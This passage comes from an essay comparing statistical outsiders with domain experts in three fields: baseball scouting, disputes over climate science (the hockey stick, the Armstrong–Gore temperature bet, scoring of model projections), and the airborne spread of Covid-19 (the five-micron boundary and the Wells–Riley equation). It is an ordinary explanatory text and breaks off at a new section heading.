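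The scouts also avoided extreme grades, giving only 1.2% of amateur hitters an overall grade above 60. Keith Law, a writer who once worked for the Toronto Blue Jays, told The Ringer that scouts risk looking foolish if they praise a player who then fails. Law said scouts used the whole scale for running speed because they could measure it with a stopwatch.

The scouts' grades for separate skills predicted better than their overall grades. A hitter's power grade was about twice as good a predictor as his overall grade, and for pitchers, fastball speed also did better. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had lost information in the same way when they combined facts in their heads. Clubs could also lose information by averaging grades. Law recalled that Toronto used to average all five tools, although its general manager did not care how fast a player ran.

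Scouts also learn slowly from their mistakes. Kiley McDaniel, a former club official, estimated that it takes at least four or five years to grade a scout's reports on low-level players. By then the club may have promoted or fired the scout. Such slow feedback makes it hard to develop the kind of intuition that Kahneman and Klein thought deserved trust. In 2002 one Reds scout wrote of a high school catcher named Joey Votto, "Not a ML prospect", meaning that Votto would never make the major leagues. Votto went on to lead the National League in on-base percentage seven times. Beane's Oakland, which valued getting on base above almost any other skill, had passed over him seven times in the 2002 draft.

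In 2001 Rany Jazayerli compared three rankings of the 40 best prospects from the year before. His own publication, Baseball Prospectus, relied on statistics, while the magazine *Baseball America* relied more on scouts. The third ranking came from the independent analyst John Sickels. Jazayerli graded each player's progress after one season, with 4 as an average grade, and gave the top-ranked players more weight. Baseball Prospectus scored 3.72, *Baseball America* 3.69 and Sickels 3.67. Treating two players differently would have put *Baseball America* first and Baseball Prospectus last.

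The test was small and covered a short period, and Jazayerli was judging the rankings of his own publication, Baseball Prospectus. He still concluded that neither method was better. Players ranked only by Baseball Prospectus did worse than those ranked only by *Baseball America*, averaging 3.33 against 4.14.

Silver then built a more sophisticated system, PECOTA, for Baseball Prospectus. It forecasts a player's career from the records of similar past players, so it chooses a reference class for each player. PECOTA produced its first list of prospects in 2006. A year later Silver wrote in Baseball Prospectus that the scouting-based lists had done "a little bit better overall", particularly on pitchers. His explanation was that scouts could look up a player's statistics, while PECOTA had no access to facts such as the speed of a fastball.

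In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Silver compared two 2006 lists of 100 prospects by counting the wins their players had produced through 2011. *Baseball America*'s players had produced 630 and PECOTA's 546, so the scouts' list did about 15% better. The comparison covers only one year's lists, and two or three stars could account for most of the gap. But Silver had built PECOTA, so he had good reason to want it to do better.

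Clinicians also usually had more information than the formula, but Grove and colleagues found that it seldom helped them. Extra information may have helped in baseball because it was better. Scouts can measure a fastball's speed with a radar gun, and that speed predicts success, while a clinician's impression from an interview may be wrong or irrelevant. *Baseball America*'s rankers had also studied the statistics, so their list did not rest on intuition alone.

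Scouts' opinions and statistics are better used together, with the opinions as an input to the formula. In 2016 Chris Mitchell added *Baseball America*'s rankings to a statistical system called KATOH, and its projections became more accurate, according to FanGraphs' *An Improved KATOH Top-100 List*. Mitchell kept publishing a version without the rankings, because including them moves the projections toward the consensus and makes them less useful for finding players the consensus has misjudged.

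Two players show why someone might want both statistics and scouts' rankings. Dylan Cozens ranked second among all prospects on statistics alone, but adding the scouts' rankings moved him down to 23rd. He played only 26 games in the major leagues. But adding the scouts' rankings also moved Luis Arraez down, from 39th to 62nd, and he later won three batting titles.

### How clubs changed

Rival clubs quickly copied Oakland, mostly by hiring people. Beane's assistant J.P. Ricciardi became Toronto's general manager in late 2001. The Boston Red Sox hired James as an adviser in 2002 and won the World Series in 2004, their first since 1918. Silver thinks that statistics spread through baseball faster than through most fields because the sport has rich data, strong competition and a clear reward for being right. According to an extract from Silver's book in Outlook Business, Beane complained that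 the other clubs had copied Oakland's best tricks and still had far more money.

Lewis praised Ricciardi for firing scouts and expected other general managers to do the same, but for a long time they did not. In a later article in its scouting series, The Ringer (2019) found that the average club had 32% more full-time scouts in 2019 than ten years earlier. Clubs had expanded their research staffs much faster, but mostly without replacing scouts.

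Statistical analysis gave clubs a reason to spend more on scouting. James had shown that players usually decline after about 30, roughly when they become free agents, so the best bargains are younger players whom the club still controls. Clubs need scouts to find them because there are few reliable statistics on high school games. Beane told Silver that this was why Oakland's scouting budget was higher than ever.

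The Houston Astros, by contrast, cut their scouts from 52 to 18 between 2016 and 2019, sent technicians to film players instead, and won the World Series in 2017. No other club had gone that far by 2019, but the pandemic then gave all of them a reason to save money. Axios' *Baseball scouts return after being sidelined by COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reported that clubs laid off about a fifth of their scouts and that analytics made it easier to manage without them. Many of those scouts never got their jobs back.

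Baseball America's counts are higher than The Ringer's because they include scouting directors and other senior staff. Its *State Of Scouting* (2021) gives 1,909 people in 2019 and 1,756 in 2021, or about 64 and 59 per club. Even after this decline, the average club had about twice as many as in 1989, when it had 30, according to Baseball America's *Scouting Staffs Aren’t Disappearing, At Least Yet*.

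The data for 2025 and 2026 are less exact. *Baseball America* cautions that clubs keep changing job titles, which makes years hard to compare precisely. Arthur (2025), in *New Front Office Data Shows Teams Are Keeping Scouts*, reported that clubs were, on average, keeping their scouts while also hiring in every other department. Some clubs still made deep cuts. In 2025 the Minnesota Twins dismissed four of the five scouts who assessed professional players, according to Minnesota Sports Fan's *MN Twins Axe Scouting Department*.

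Scouts' work has changed more than the number of scouts has. Radar systems now record the speed and spin of every pitch at nearly all minor league parks and many colleges, so clubs no longer need to send a person with a radar gun. Statistical prospect lists have also begun to include information that PECOTA lacked in 2007. FanGraphs' *OOPSY 2026 Top 100 Prospects*, for example, describes a system that has used fastball speed since 2025.

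Clubs also feed scouts' grades into their models. Sig Mejdal, who worked for Houston and later Baltimore, told The Ringer that analysts first correct for each scout's habits, since some use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. He said scouts "add tremendous predictive ability" after the analysts have got what they can from the numbers. Meehl's followers recommended a similar arrangement for clinicians, in which people make the observations and a formula combines them.

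Many scouts dislike how clubs now use statistical models. Baseball America surveyed 27 scouts anonymously in the winter of 2024–25, and 18 had little or no confidence in the future of scouting. One complained that clubs "want the grades for the model, not the words". But 22 said their own club gave their reports at least a reasonable amount of weight, and as many felt secure in their jobs as felt worried. Several wanted a blend of scouting and data, so they had accepted part of the analysts' case, though they still objected to how much authority the models had.

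The scouts named the Los Angeles Dodgers both the club friendliest to scouts and the best at identifying talent. Some took the Dodgers' 2024 World Series win as evidence that keeping scouts is worthwhile. This is weak evidence, because scouts may well rate a club's judgment higher when it listens to scouts, and the Dodgers also spend more on players than almost any other club.

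## Climate scientists and their statistical critics

Critics can doubt climate scientists' claims for much longer than they can doubt a baseball club's judgment of a player. The club learns within a few years whether it was right, while climate scientists make claims about temperatures a thousand years ago and a hundred years from now. The best-known claims come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews the research every few years. From about 2003, people with quantitative skills but no background in climate science challenged the IPCC's account of past temperatures, the thermometer record, and the IPCC's projections of future warming.

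Climate scientists routinely use statistics and computer models, and the critics complained that the scientists used them badly, so neither side relied mainly on intuition.

### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999 the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues published estimates of Northern Hemisphere temperatures back to the year 1000. Thermometers didn't exist for most of that time, so the scientists used tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records that vary with temperature. They compared these records with thermometer readings from the twentieth century and used the relationship to estimate earlier temperatures. Their graph showed a slow decline for nine centuries and then a steep rise, like a hockey stick lying on its side. The IPCC displayed it prominently in its 2001 report.

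Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian mining consultant, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, tried to reproduce the graph. Their main technical criticism, published in 2005, concerned principal component analysis, which condenses many similar series into a few patterns that account for most of the variation. Mann's team had used it on dozens of North American tree-ring records. Analysts normally first subtract each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted only its twentieth-century average.

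Suppose two tree-ring series cover 580 years, and both vary from year to year with a variance of 1. Series A has the same average throughout, while series B is one unit higher during the last 80 years. If the analyst subtracts each series' average over all 580 years, as is normal, the variances are 1 and about 1.12, so the two series count almost equally. If the analyst subtracts only the average of the last 80 years, series B lies one unit below zero for the first 500 years, and its apparent variance rises to about 1.86. The method gives more weight to series with larger variance, so it now favors series B. When McIntyre and McKitrick applied this procedure to random series with long-lasting wobbles but no real trend, the leading pattern nearly always looked like a hockey stick.

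They were right about the fault, but that did not mean the graph was wrong. The statistician Edward Wegman confirmed the fault in a 2006 report to a congressional committee, but he did not calculate the corrected temperature curve. That year, a panel that included climate scientists and statisticians also reported on the dispute for the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. It said that researchers should avoid this way of subtracting averages, but that it had not had much effect on the final curve.

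The panel had high confidence that the last decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years. It had less confidence in temperature estimates from 900 to 1600, but considered it plausible that the recent decades were the warmest in a thousand years. It had even less confidence in the original team's claims about a single decade, the 1990s, and a single year, 1998.

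Later reconstructions have supported the main conclusion. In 2019 an international group, the PAGES 2k Consortium, applied seven statistical methods to a larger collection of records and found that the fastest sustained warming of the past 2,000 years occurred in the late twentieth century. Many newer curves also show larger natural swings than the nearly straight handle of the original graph, so the critics had reason to doubt its smoothness. Specialists have dropped the faulty step and now share data and code more freely. Even so, McIntyre and McKitrick did not accept the graph, and Mann did not agree that the fault was important.

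### Checking the thermometers

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had publicly endorsed McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism. He also doubted the thermometer record, because cities had grown around weather stations, many stations stood next to buildings or asphalt, and the scientists who kept the record used only some of the stations and adjusted old readings. In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to check the record from scratch. Some of the money came from a foundation of Charles Koch, whose companies refine oil, so skeptics could hardly dismiss the project as the work of their opponents.

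The team collected data from more than 36,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used. When a station's readings suddenly jumped, perhaps because someone had moved the station, the team cut the record at that point and treated the two parts as separate stations, so they didn't have to estimate a correction. To test for the effect of cities, they repeated the analysis with only very rural stations.

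In 2011 Muller's team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely matched the existing records, and that cities had no detectable effect on the trend. In 2012 Muller announced that he was a converted skeptic and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. His own evidence for the human cause was weaker than his evidence for the warming, because it rested mainly on how well a curve based on carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperatures. Other scientists had stronger evidence for the human cause.

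Anthony Watts, a blogger and former television weatherman who had organized a survey of badly placed weather stations, had promised to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found. When the results came out, he rejected them, objecting to the period they covered and to their release before peer review. Muller had a specific doubt that data could resolve, and he did the analysis himself, which probably made the answer easier for him to accept.

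### An audit of the forecasts

J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kesten Green of Monash University in Australia specialized in forecasting methods. Armstrong had helped condense the research on forecasting into 140 general principles. In *Global Warming*, Green and Armstrong (2007) checked the chapter on climate models in the IPCC's 2007 report against these principles. They had enough information to rate 89 and judged that the IPCC had violated 72 of them.

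Some of these principles, such as disclosing methods fully, are common sense, but others, such as keeping methods simple, are more debatable for a physical science. Green and Armstrong were the only raters, and each spent about an hour on the ratings, using software they had helped to develop. By the time they published the audit, nobody had accepted their invitation to repeat it.

In 2007, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong criticized the IPCC's chapter on climate models. They argued that errors multiply in complex models, that models only express experts' opinions in mathematical form, and that nobody gets useful feedback on forecasts for the distant future. They cited Tetlock's study of political experts as evidence that expert forecasts have no value, which is more than the study showed. They concluded that the best forecast was no change. They also rejected the IPCC's distinction between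 forecasts and projections, noting that the chapter used "forecast" and related words 37 times.

In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, the NASA climate modeler Gavin Schmidt (2007) replied that Green and Armstrong had apparently read one chapter and spoken to none of the roughly 20 modeling groups. He said they wrongly supposed that modelers base their projections on past temperatures. Modelers rely on the equations of physics, and had successfully forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

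Other forecasting specialists thought Green and Armstrong were partly right. Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, agreed that the IPCC should have shown how accurate its models were compared with simple alternatives. But they found the argument for a "no change" forecast weak over 10 to 20 years, and their own tests added to the evidence of warming. Simple statistical methods that allowed for a trend predicted global temperature about as well as a complex British model. *An evaluation of decadal probability forecasts from state-of-the-art climate models* likewise reports that a simple statistical model often did better than the simulations. The outsiders were therefore right that the complex models gained little accuracy from their complexity over a decade or so, but the simple methods that matched the British model assumed a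 continuing trend, not "no change".

### The ten-year bet

In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president and climate campaigner, to a $10,000 bet for charity. Gore could choose any climate model, Armstrong would forecast no change in temperature, and whoever had the smaller errors over ten years would win. Gore declined, so Armstrong ran the contest on his website without an opponent.

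Armstrong assigned Gore a forecast of 0.03°C of warming a year, taken from an IPCC projection of the early 1990s. The IPCC's 2007 report projected about 0.02°C a year for the next two decades. According to the blog HotWhopper (2018), a harsh critic of Armstrong, the written terms also changed over time, from ten weather stations to a British record of surface temperatures and then to a satellite record of the lower atmosphere.

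Both forecasts started from the average temperature of 2007. If that average is *T*₀, the errors for a temperature *T* measured *k* years later are

no change: |*T* − *T*₀|

warming: |*T* − (*T*₀ + 0.03*k*)|

*Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2009) defines the score as a method's total error divided by the total error of the no-change forecast, so a warming forecast wins if its score is below 1. Armstrong also counted the months in which each forecast was more accurate.

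The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2007) that Armstrong could win even if the world warmed, as long as it warmed by less than half the forecast amount. Armstrong told Econlib that the bet was about the size of the errors, not direction. The halfway mark rises by 0.015°C a year, only slightly slower than the warming the IPCC actually projected.

A comment on the blog Moyhu (2018) gives satellite averages for each half of the decade, which are enough for a rough score. The 2007 average was about 0.16°C on the same scale.

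| | Observed | No change | Gap | 0.03°C a year | Gap | 0.02°C a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 2013–2017 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| **Average gap** | | | **0.105** | | **0.14** | | **0.085** |

A forecast of no change is more accurate than a forecast of 0.03°C of warming a year, which is also what Armstrong found using monthly data. It is slightly less accurate than a forecast of 0.02°C a year, the rate that the IPCC had projected. A reader of HotWhopper calculated that starting the warming forecast about 0.04°C lower would also have reversed Armstrong's result.

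In January 2018 Armstrong claimed a moral victory, but engineering professor John Abraham told Fox News that climate models had done much better. Armstrong was adding up forecast errors from a warm starting year, while his critics looked at the slope of temperatures between 2008 and 2017. That slope was about 0.045°C a year in the satellite record, steeper than either warming forecast. It was also partly due to luck, because the decade began with a cold year and ended soon after a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures.

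### Trend against noise

Suppose the true trend is 0.2°C per decade and single years stray from it at random by about 0.1°C (one standard deviation). The standard error of a trend measured over *N* years is then

0.1 × √(12 / (*N*³ − *N*)) °C per year

The standard error of a 10-year trend is about 0.11°C per decade, so the measured trend could easily come out anywhere from about zero to 0.4°C per decade. Over 30 years the standard error falls to about 0.02°C per decade, and the trend is easy to distinguish from zero. Trends in real temperatures are somewhat harder to detect, because warm years tend to follow warm years.

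Armstrong's rules made the test weaker still, because the whole result depended on one starting year. With the same assumptions, "no change" would win nearly 40% of the time even if the IPCC's projection of 0.2°C per decade were exactly right. Armstrong put his own chance of winning at somewhat under 70%, given natural variation. An observer who trusted both sides equally at the start should therefore have been at most about 65% confident in Armstrong's side after he won.

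Schmidt (2021), in *Don't climate bet against the house*, reported that the satellite temperature trend from 2007 to 2020 was above 0.03°C a year, and that the warming forecast had already become more accurate than the forecast of no change when scored on yearly averages.

Climate scientists also erred when they made bold claims about short periods. In 2008, one group forecast a temporary cooling. Colleagues who wrote for the blog RealClimate offered them a bet, which they did not take. The forecast failed (RealClimate, *And the winner is…*, 2015). A few scientists predicted that Arctic summer sea ice would soon disappear, and Gore publicized the idea. Schmidt (2025), in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*, says most of the field never accepted these predictions and that events soon disproved them.

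### Scoring a projection whose assumptions failed

A climate model calculates warming from assumptions about future greenhouse gases. If a modeler assumes too much gas, the model may be right about the climate and still give the wrong temperature. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found a way to separate the two errors. (Schmidt was one of the authors, so a defender of the models helped to mark them, but the team published its data and code.)

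A study compared 17 projections that scientists had published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. It used five temperature records, including Berkeley Earth's. A projection passed if the 95% uncertainty range for its difference from the observed trend included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

They then took account of what the modelers had assumed about forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Scientists measure forcing in watts per square meter. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing differed significantly from the best estimates of what had happened. The adjustment works like this, with invented numbers:

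1. Divide the projected warming by the projected increase in forcing. If a model projected 0.9°C from an extra 1.5 watts, the result is 0.6°C per watt.
2. Do the same for the real world. If the planet warmed by 0.6°C and forcing rose by 1 watt, the result is also 0.6°C per watt.
3. Multiply both by 3.7, the number of watts that doubling carbon dioxide adds. Both come to about 2.2°C, roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled.
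4. Compare the two figures, allowing for uncertainty. Hausfather and colleagues combined the five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of past forcing, for 5,000 versions of the real-world figure.

This invented model projected 50% too much warming, but its response to greenhouse gases was exactly right. After the adjustment, 14 of the 17 real projections passed, including five that had failed before, while one that had passed now failed. In 1970 the meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell projected the temperature correctly because his calculation used a climate that was too sensitive and a forcing that was too low, and the two errors offset each other.

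The best-known example is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which the 1988 paper called the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

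Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection against "no change", the benchmark that Green and Armstrong had demanded. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does worse than "no change" scores below 0. The average was 0.69 with or without the adjustment, and none of the 17 had a median score below 0. Hansen's middle scenario scored 0.48 before the adjustment and 0.79 after it. The projections from the 1970s are the most impressive, because scientists then believed that the world had been cooling for decades, so neither assuming no change nor extending the trend would have predicted warming.

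The adjustment assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing, so it works poorly when forcing changes abruptly, as in Hansen's lowest scenario, where forcing levels off after 2000. It also depends on estimates of past forcing, which are uncertain mainly because of the effect of airborne particles, as Schmidt (2019) acknowledges in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*

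In a comment on the same post, the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. objected that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He also reposted an earlier comment, in which he accepted that nobody could have foreseen future emissions but argued that the two higher scenarios were fair tests and that temperatures had fallen short of both. His view is reasonable if the question is what the temperature would be in 2017. But a government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know how much warming a given amount of gas will cause, and the adjusted score is the better measure of that.

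An adjustment like this could be used to excuse any failed prediction. Hausfather and colleagues reduced that risk by applying one formula to every projection, including the successful ones, and by using assumptions that the modelers had written down beforehand. Critics of Imperial College's Report 9, a 2020 projection of Covid-19 deaths, also had to decide whether to judge its assumptions or its calculations.

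In their 2009 paper, Green, Armstrong and Soon applied the IPCC's projected warming rate of 0.03°C a year to the period from 1851 to 1975 and found errors more than seven times as large as those from a forecast of no change. But they ignored the fact that the IPCC had projected that rate for a future with far higher emissions than the nineteenth century had, so their test shows little about the IPCC's models.

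Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 report out of their main analysis because the decade to 2017, almost exactly the period of Armstrong's bet, was too short to support many useful conclusions.

### Temperatures since the bet

Armstrong did not change his mind, and when the ten years ended he offered to extend the bet to 2027. Green repeated the attack on climate forecasts with Soon in *Evidence-based Forecasting for Climate Change*. Their 2009 paper with Armstrong had made a bolder forecast, that every year of this century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. In the main surface records, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all more than 0.5°C warmer than 2008, and 2024 was the warmest year measured so far.

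In 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman made a better-designed bet with Caplan and Alex Tabarrok, another economist. He bet that the average temperature for 2015–2029 would be more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014, and offered odds of 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. Fifteen-year averages remove most of the noise. Bauman wins if the 2015–2029 average is more than 0.68°C above the twentieth-century average, and the first 11 years averaged 1.01°C above it, according to Stand Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet with Bryan Caplan* (2026). Caplan and Tabarrok can now win only if the last four years are about 1.24°C colder than the previous 11.

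Specialists now disagree about whether warming has sped up. A 2024 study led by the statistician Claudie Beaulieu found no detectable change in the rate since the 1970s. In an analysis first circulated in 2025, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from temperature records. They found that warming had risen from just under 0.2°C per decade to about 0.35°C in the most recent decade.

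Both sides could be competent, because whether a trend can be detected depends on the noise around it. Over ten years, a warming trend of 0.15°C per decade is only a little larger than its standard error of 0.11°C, so it is hard to detect in the raw data. If removing the known natural effects halves the noise, the trend becomes almost three times its standard error. Part of the trend could still be spurious if the analysts have removed too little of the recent El Niño's effect.

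Faster warming would not necessarily mean the models were wrong. Countries have cut sulfur pollution, which reflects sunlight, so forcing has probably risen faster than before. A fair score would have to use the actual forcing.

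## Airborne infection: aerosol scientists and infection-control doctors

In early 2020 health officials had to decide within weeks how Covid-19 spreads, whereas climate scientists and their critics could argue for decades while the temperature record grew. Most infection-control doctors, who work to stop diseases spreading in hospitals, thought the virus travelled in droplets that soon fall to the ground. Physicists, chemists and engineers who study aerosols, which are particles light enough to float, thought people were also catching it from shared air.

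The aerosol scientists were quantitative outsiders in medicine but domain experts on how particles move. If droplets carry the virus, keeping a metre or two apart, washing hands and wearing a surgical mask should prevent most infections. If people inhale it from the air in a room, they also need ventilation, and hospital staff may need respirators such as the N95, which seal against the face and filter out fine particles.

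### The five-micron boundary

Medical guidance classed particles wider than five microns (five thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets and smaller ones as aerosols. Droplets supposedly landed within one or two metres of the patient.

Basic physics contradicts this. A particle falling through still air quickly reaches a steady speed, at which the drag of the air balances its weight:

6π*ηRU* = *mg*

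Here *η* is the viscosity of air, *R* the particle's radius, *U* its falling speed, *m* its mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so falling speed grows with the square of the radius, and a particle half as wide takes four times as long to fall. *Aerosol persistence in relation to possible transmission of SARS-CoV-2* gives nine minutes for a particle 10 microns across to fall 1.5 metres. By the same rule, a five-micron particle takes 36 minutes and a 100-micron particle about five seconds. Indoor air moves at a few centimetres per second, dozens of times faster than a five-micron particle falls, so it can carry such a particle across a room.

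Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced the boundary to a mix-up. In 1934 William Wells, an American tuberculosis researcher, put the line between falling and floating droplets at about 100 microns. Other researchers, studying how dust harms the lungs, found that only particles of about one to five microns reach the deepest part, where tuberculosis takes hold. Later public health writers seem to have confused the two findings, using a figure for how deep a particle gets into the lungs as the figure for how long it stays in the air. Depth matters less for Covid-19, because the virus can start an infection in the nose.

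Doctors had historical reasons to distrust the idea of infection through the air. For centuries people had wrongly blamed epidemics of diseases such as cholera and malaria on "miasma", or bad air. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued that respiratory diseases spread almost entirely by close contact. Doctors saw that people near a patient were the most likely to fall ill, which seemed to confirm his view. But exhaled aerosols are also most concentrated near the patient's mouth, so airborne spread would produce the same pattern.

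Wells's team proved that tuberculosis is airborne by exposing guinea pigs to the air of a tuberculosis ward, and published the results in 1962. Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had doubted that airborne spread mattered in nature. In the 1980s he conceded that Wells had been right about measles.

### From "NOT airborne" to "through the air"

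On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media and called the contrary view misinformation. It made an exception for certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. In April, 36 experts warned the WHO that airborne spread was important, according to Scimex's *Science rejected, lives lost*. In July, 239 scientists made the same argument in an open letter to health agencies. The WHO then accepted that airborne spread was possible but still thought it unlikely.

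In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) describe how the WHO and CDC changed their positions. Several of these researchers had campaigned for the change, so they were not neutral. The WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, although ventilation does little against droplets that fall. On April 30, 2021 it said that aerosols were important but still avoided the word "airborne", which appeared on one of its web pages that December. The CDC accepted airborne spread on its website in September 2020, removed the text three days later, and acknowledged in May 2021 that inhaling aerosols was important.

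In April 2024 the WHO and four public health agencies, including the CDC, agreed on new terms in the WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology*. They dropped the size boundary and called the particles an infected person breathes out, whatever their size, "infectious respiratory particles". Infection "through the air" now covers both inhaling particles at any distance and "direct deposition", when particles land on someone's eyes, nose or mouth at short range.

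### The Wells–Riley equation

The aerosol scientists' main mathematical tool came from Wells and a colleague, Richard Riley. It estimates the risk of infection in a shared room. Nobody knew how many virus particles it takes to cause Covid-19, so the equation counts infectious doses in "quanta". A person who inhales one quantum has a 63% chance of infection. The risk *p* after inhaling *n* quanta is

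*p* = 1 − e^(−*n*)

where *n* = *C* × *Q* × *D*. Here *C* is the average number of quanta in a cubic metre of air, *Q* the air a person breathes in an hour and *D* the number of hours in the room. If one infected person starts breathing out quanta into a clean room and the air mixes evenly, the average concentration is

*C* = *E*/(*λV*) × [1 − (1 − e^(−*λD*))/(*λD*)]

*E* is the number of quanta the infected person emits per hour, and *V* is the volume of the room. The loss rate *λ* combines ventilation, settling on surfaces and the decay of the virus. At a rate of 1 per hour, the room loses quanta as fast as if one room volume of clean air entered every hour. The term in square brackets accounts for the time the concentration takes to build up.

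On March 10, 2020, 61 people attended a two-and-a-half-hour rehearsal of the Skagit Valley Chorale, a choir in Washington State. One had cold-like symptoms and later tested positive for COVID-19. Of the other 60, 32 had confirmed cases and 20 had probable ones. Two people died. The singers had used hand sanitizer and avoided handshakes. In *Transmission of SARS‐CoV‐2 by inhalation of respiratory aerosol*, Miller, Nazaroff and colleagues (2020) found from the seating plan that cases occurred throughout the room, although nobody had sat within three metres in front of the sick singer. Only about six others had used the same restroom as that singer.

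Miller and colleagues estimated the values for the equation:

| Symbol | Meaning | Choir rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Quanta emitted | 970 per hour |
| *V* | Volume of the hall | 810 m³ |
| *λ* | Loss rate | 0.6 per hour |
| *D* | Duration | 2.5 hours |
| *Q* | Air breathed by each person | 1.0 m³ per hour |

The average concentration is then 970/(0.6 × 810) × 0.48, or about 0.96 quanta per cubic metre. Each singer inhales 0.96 × 1.0 × 2.5 = 2.4 quanta, which gives a 91% risk of infection. This is slightly above the observed range of 53–87% because 0.6 is the lowest loss rate that Miller and colleagues considered possible. A rate of 1.9, near the middle of their range, gives a risk of 71%. Raising the rate to 5 through better ventilation and filtering would cut the risk to 42%. At the original rate of 0.6, a half-hour rehearsal would carry a 13% risk.

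This calculation assumes that the virus was airborne, so it cannot prove that it was. Miller and colleagues worked backwards from the number of infections to find the 970. They also treated everyone as sharing one room throughout, although the choir split into two groups for 45 minutes. They checked whether 970 was plausible by comparing it with measurements of the virus in hospital air. The figures matched only if about one infectious virus is enough to infect someone, but for the related SARS virus of 2003, the dose that made half of people ill was about 280. The seating plan and the singers' precautions are better evidence than the equation for how the virus spread that evening.

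### Superspreading, distance and the outdoors

The equation is more useful for comparing outbreaks. *Analysis of two choir outbreaks acting in concert* describes two choirs in Berlin in 2020. In one, 58 of the 65 members studied became cases, and in the other 10 of 42. The researchers measured the particles that selected singers gave off and calculated that the air in the first room held about eight times as many particles from the infected singer as the air in the second. The first choir also sang in a smaller room and was exposed for at least half an hour longer. The researchers estimated that the chance of infection at long range was 90% in the first choir and 16% in the second. Shared air therefore accounts well for the difference, although spread at close range may have contributed too.

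In January 2020 ten people from three families fell ill after eating at neighbouring tables in a restaurant in Guangzhou, China. Tellier (2022), in *COVID-19: the case for aerosol transmission*, reports that the virus passed between people up to 4.6 metres apart. Engineers used tracer smoke and computer simulations to show that an air conditioner had recirculated air over those three tables, with almost no fresh air coming in. No one else in the restaurant, including the waiters, became infected, and a first review of the security video showed no close contact between the families.

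Outdoor spread was rare. Miller and colleagues cite a Japanese study that put the odds of passing on the virus 18.7 times higher in closed spaces than in the open air. Droplets fall equally fast indoors and outdoors, so if they caused most infections, a conversation in a park should be nearly as risky as one in an office. Aerosols explain the gap much better, because fresh air dilutes them. The size of the gap is uncertain, because contact tracers can more easily identify people who shared a room than strangers who passed in the street.

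### The doctors' case

The doctors argued that a truly airborne virus would spread much faster. In *Risk of SARS-CoV-2 transmission by aerosols, the rational use of masks*, published in July 2020, one group compared reproduction numbers, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune. The number was about 2 for Covid-19 and 18 for measles. Covid-19 patients infected only about 10–15% of the people they lived with. The group accepted that one singer could infect a whole choir, but suggested that this was because singing throws out a mass of droplets and the singers sat close together. According to *Transmission of Respiratory Viral Diseases to Health Care Workers*, the CDC also thought at first that droplets or contaminated objects could explain the Skagit choir outbreak.

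The doctors also wanted stronger proof. Michael Klompas and two colleagues at Harvard argued in *JAMA* that month that finding viral genes in the air does not show that the air infects people, and that a laboratory machine spraying virus into a chamber is a poor stand-in for a patient. Doctors used to randomized trials considered a seating plan and an equation weak evidence.

Respirators were scarce and expensive in 2020. If hospitals had been required to treat every Covid-19 patient like a tuberculosis patient, with respirators and special rooms, poor countries could not have complied, and rich ones might have run out of respirators for the most dangerous procedures.

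Randomized trials of masks did not clearly support the aerosol scientists. In a Danish trial of about 6,000 people, 1.8% of those advised to wear surgical masks caught the virus, against 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In Bangladesh, a trial in 600 villages found that promoting masks reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%, though the benefit was clear only for surgical masks. Mark Loeb and colleagues compared surgical masks with N95 respirators in about 1,000 health workers in four countries. About 10.5% of the surgical mask group and 9.3% of the respirator group became infected. The results were consistent with surgical masks carrying a risk of infection anywhere from 23% lower to 69% higher than respirators.

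### The replies, and the standard of proof

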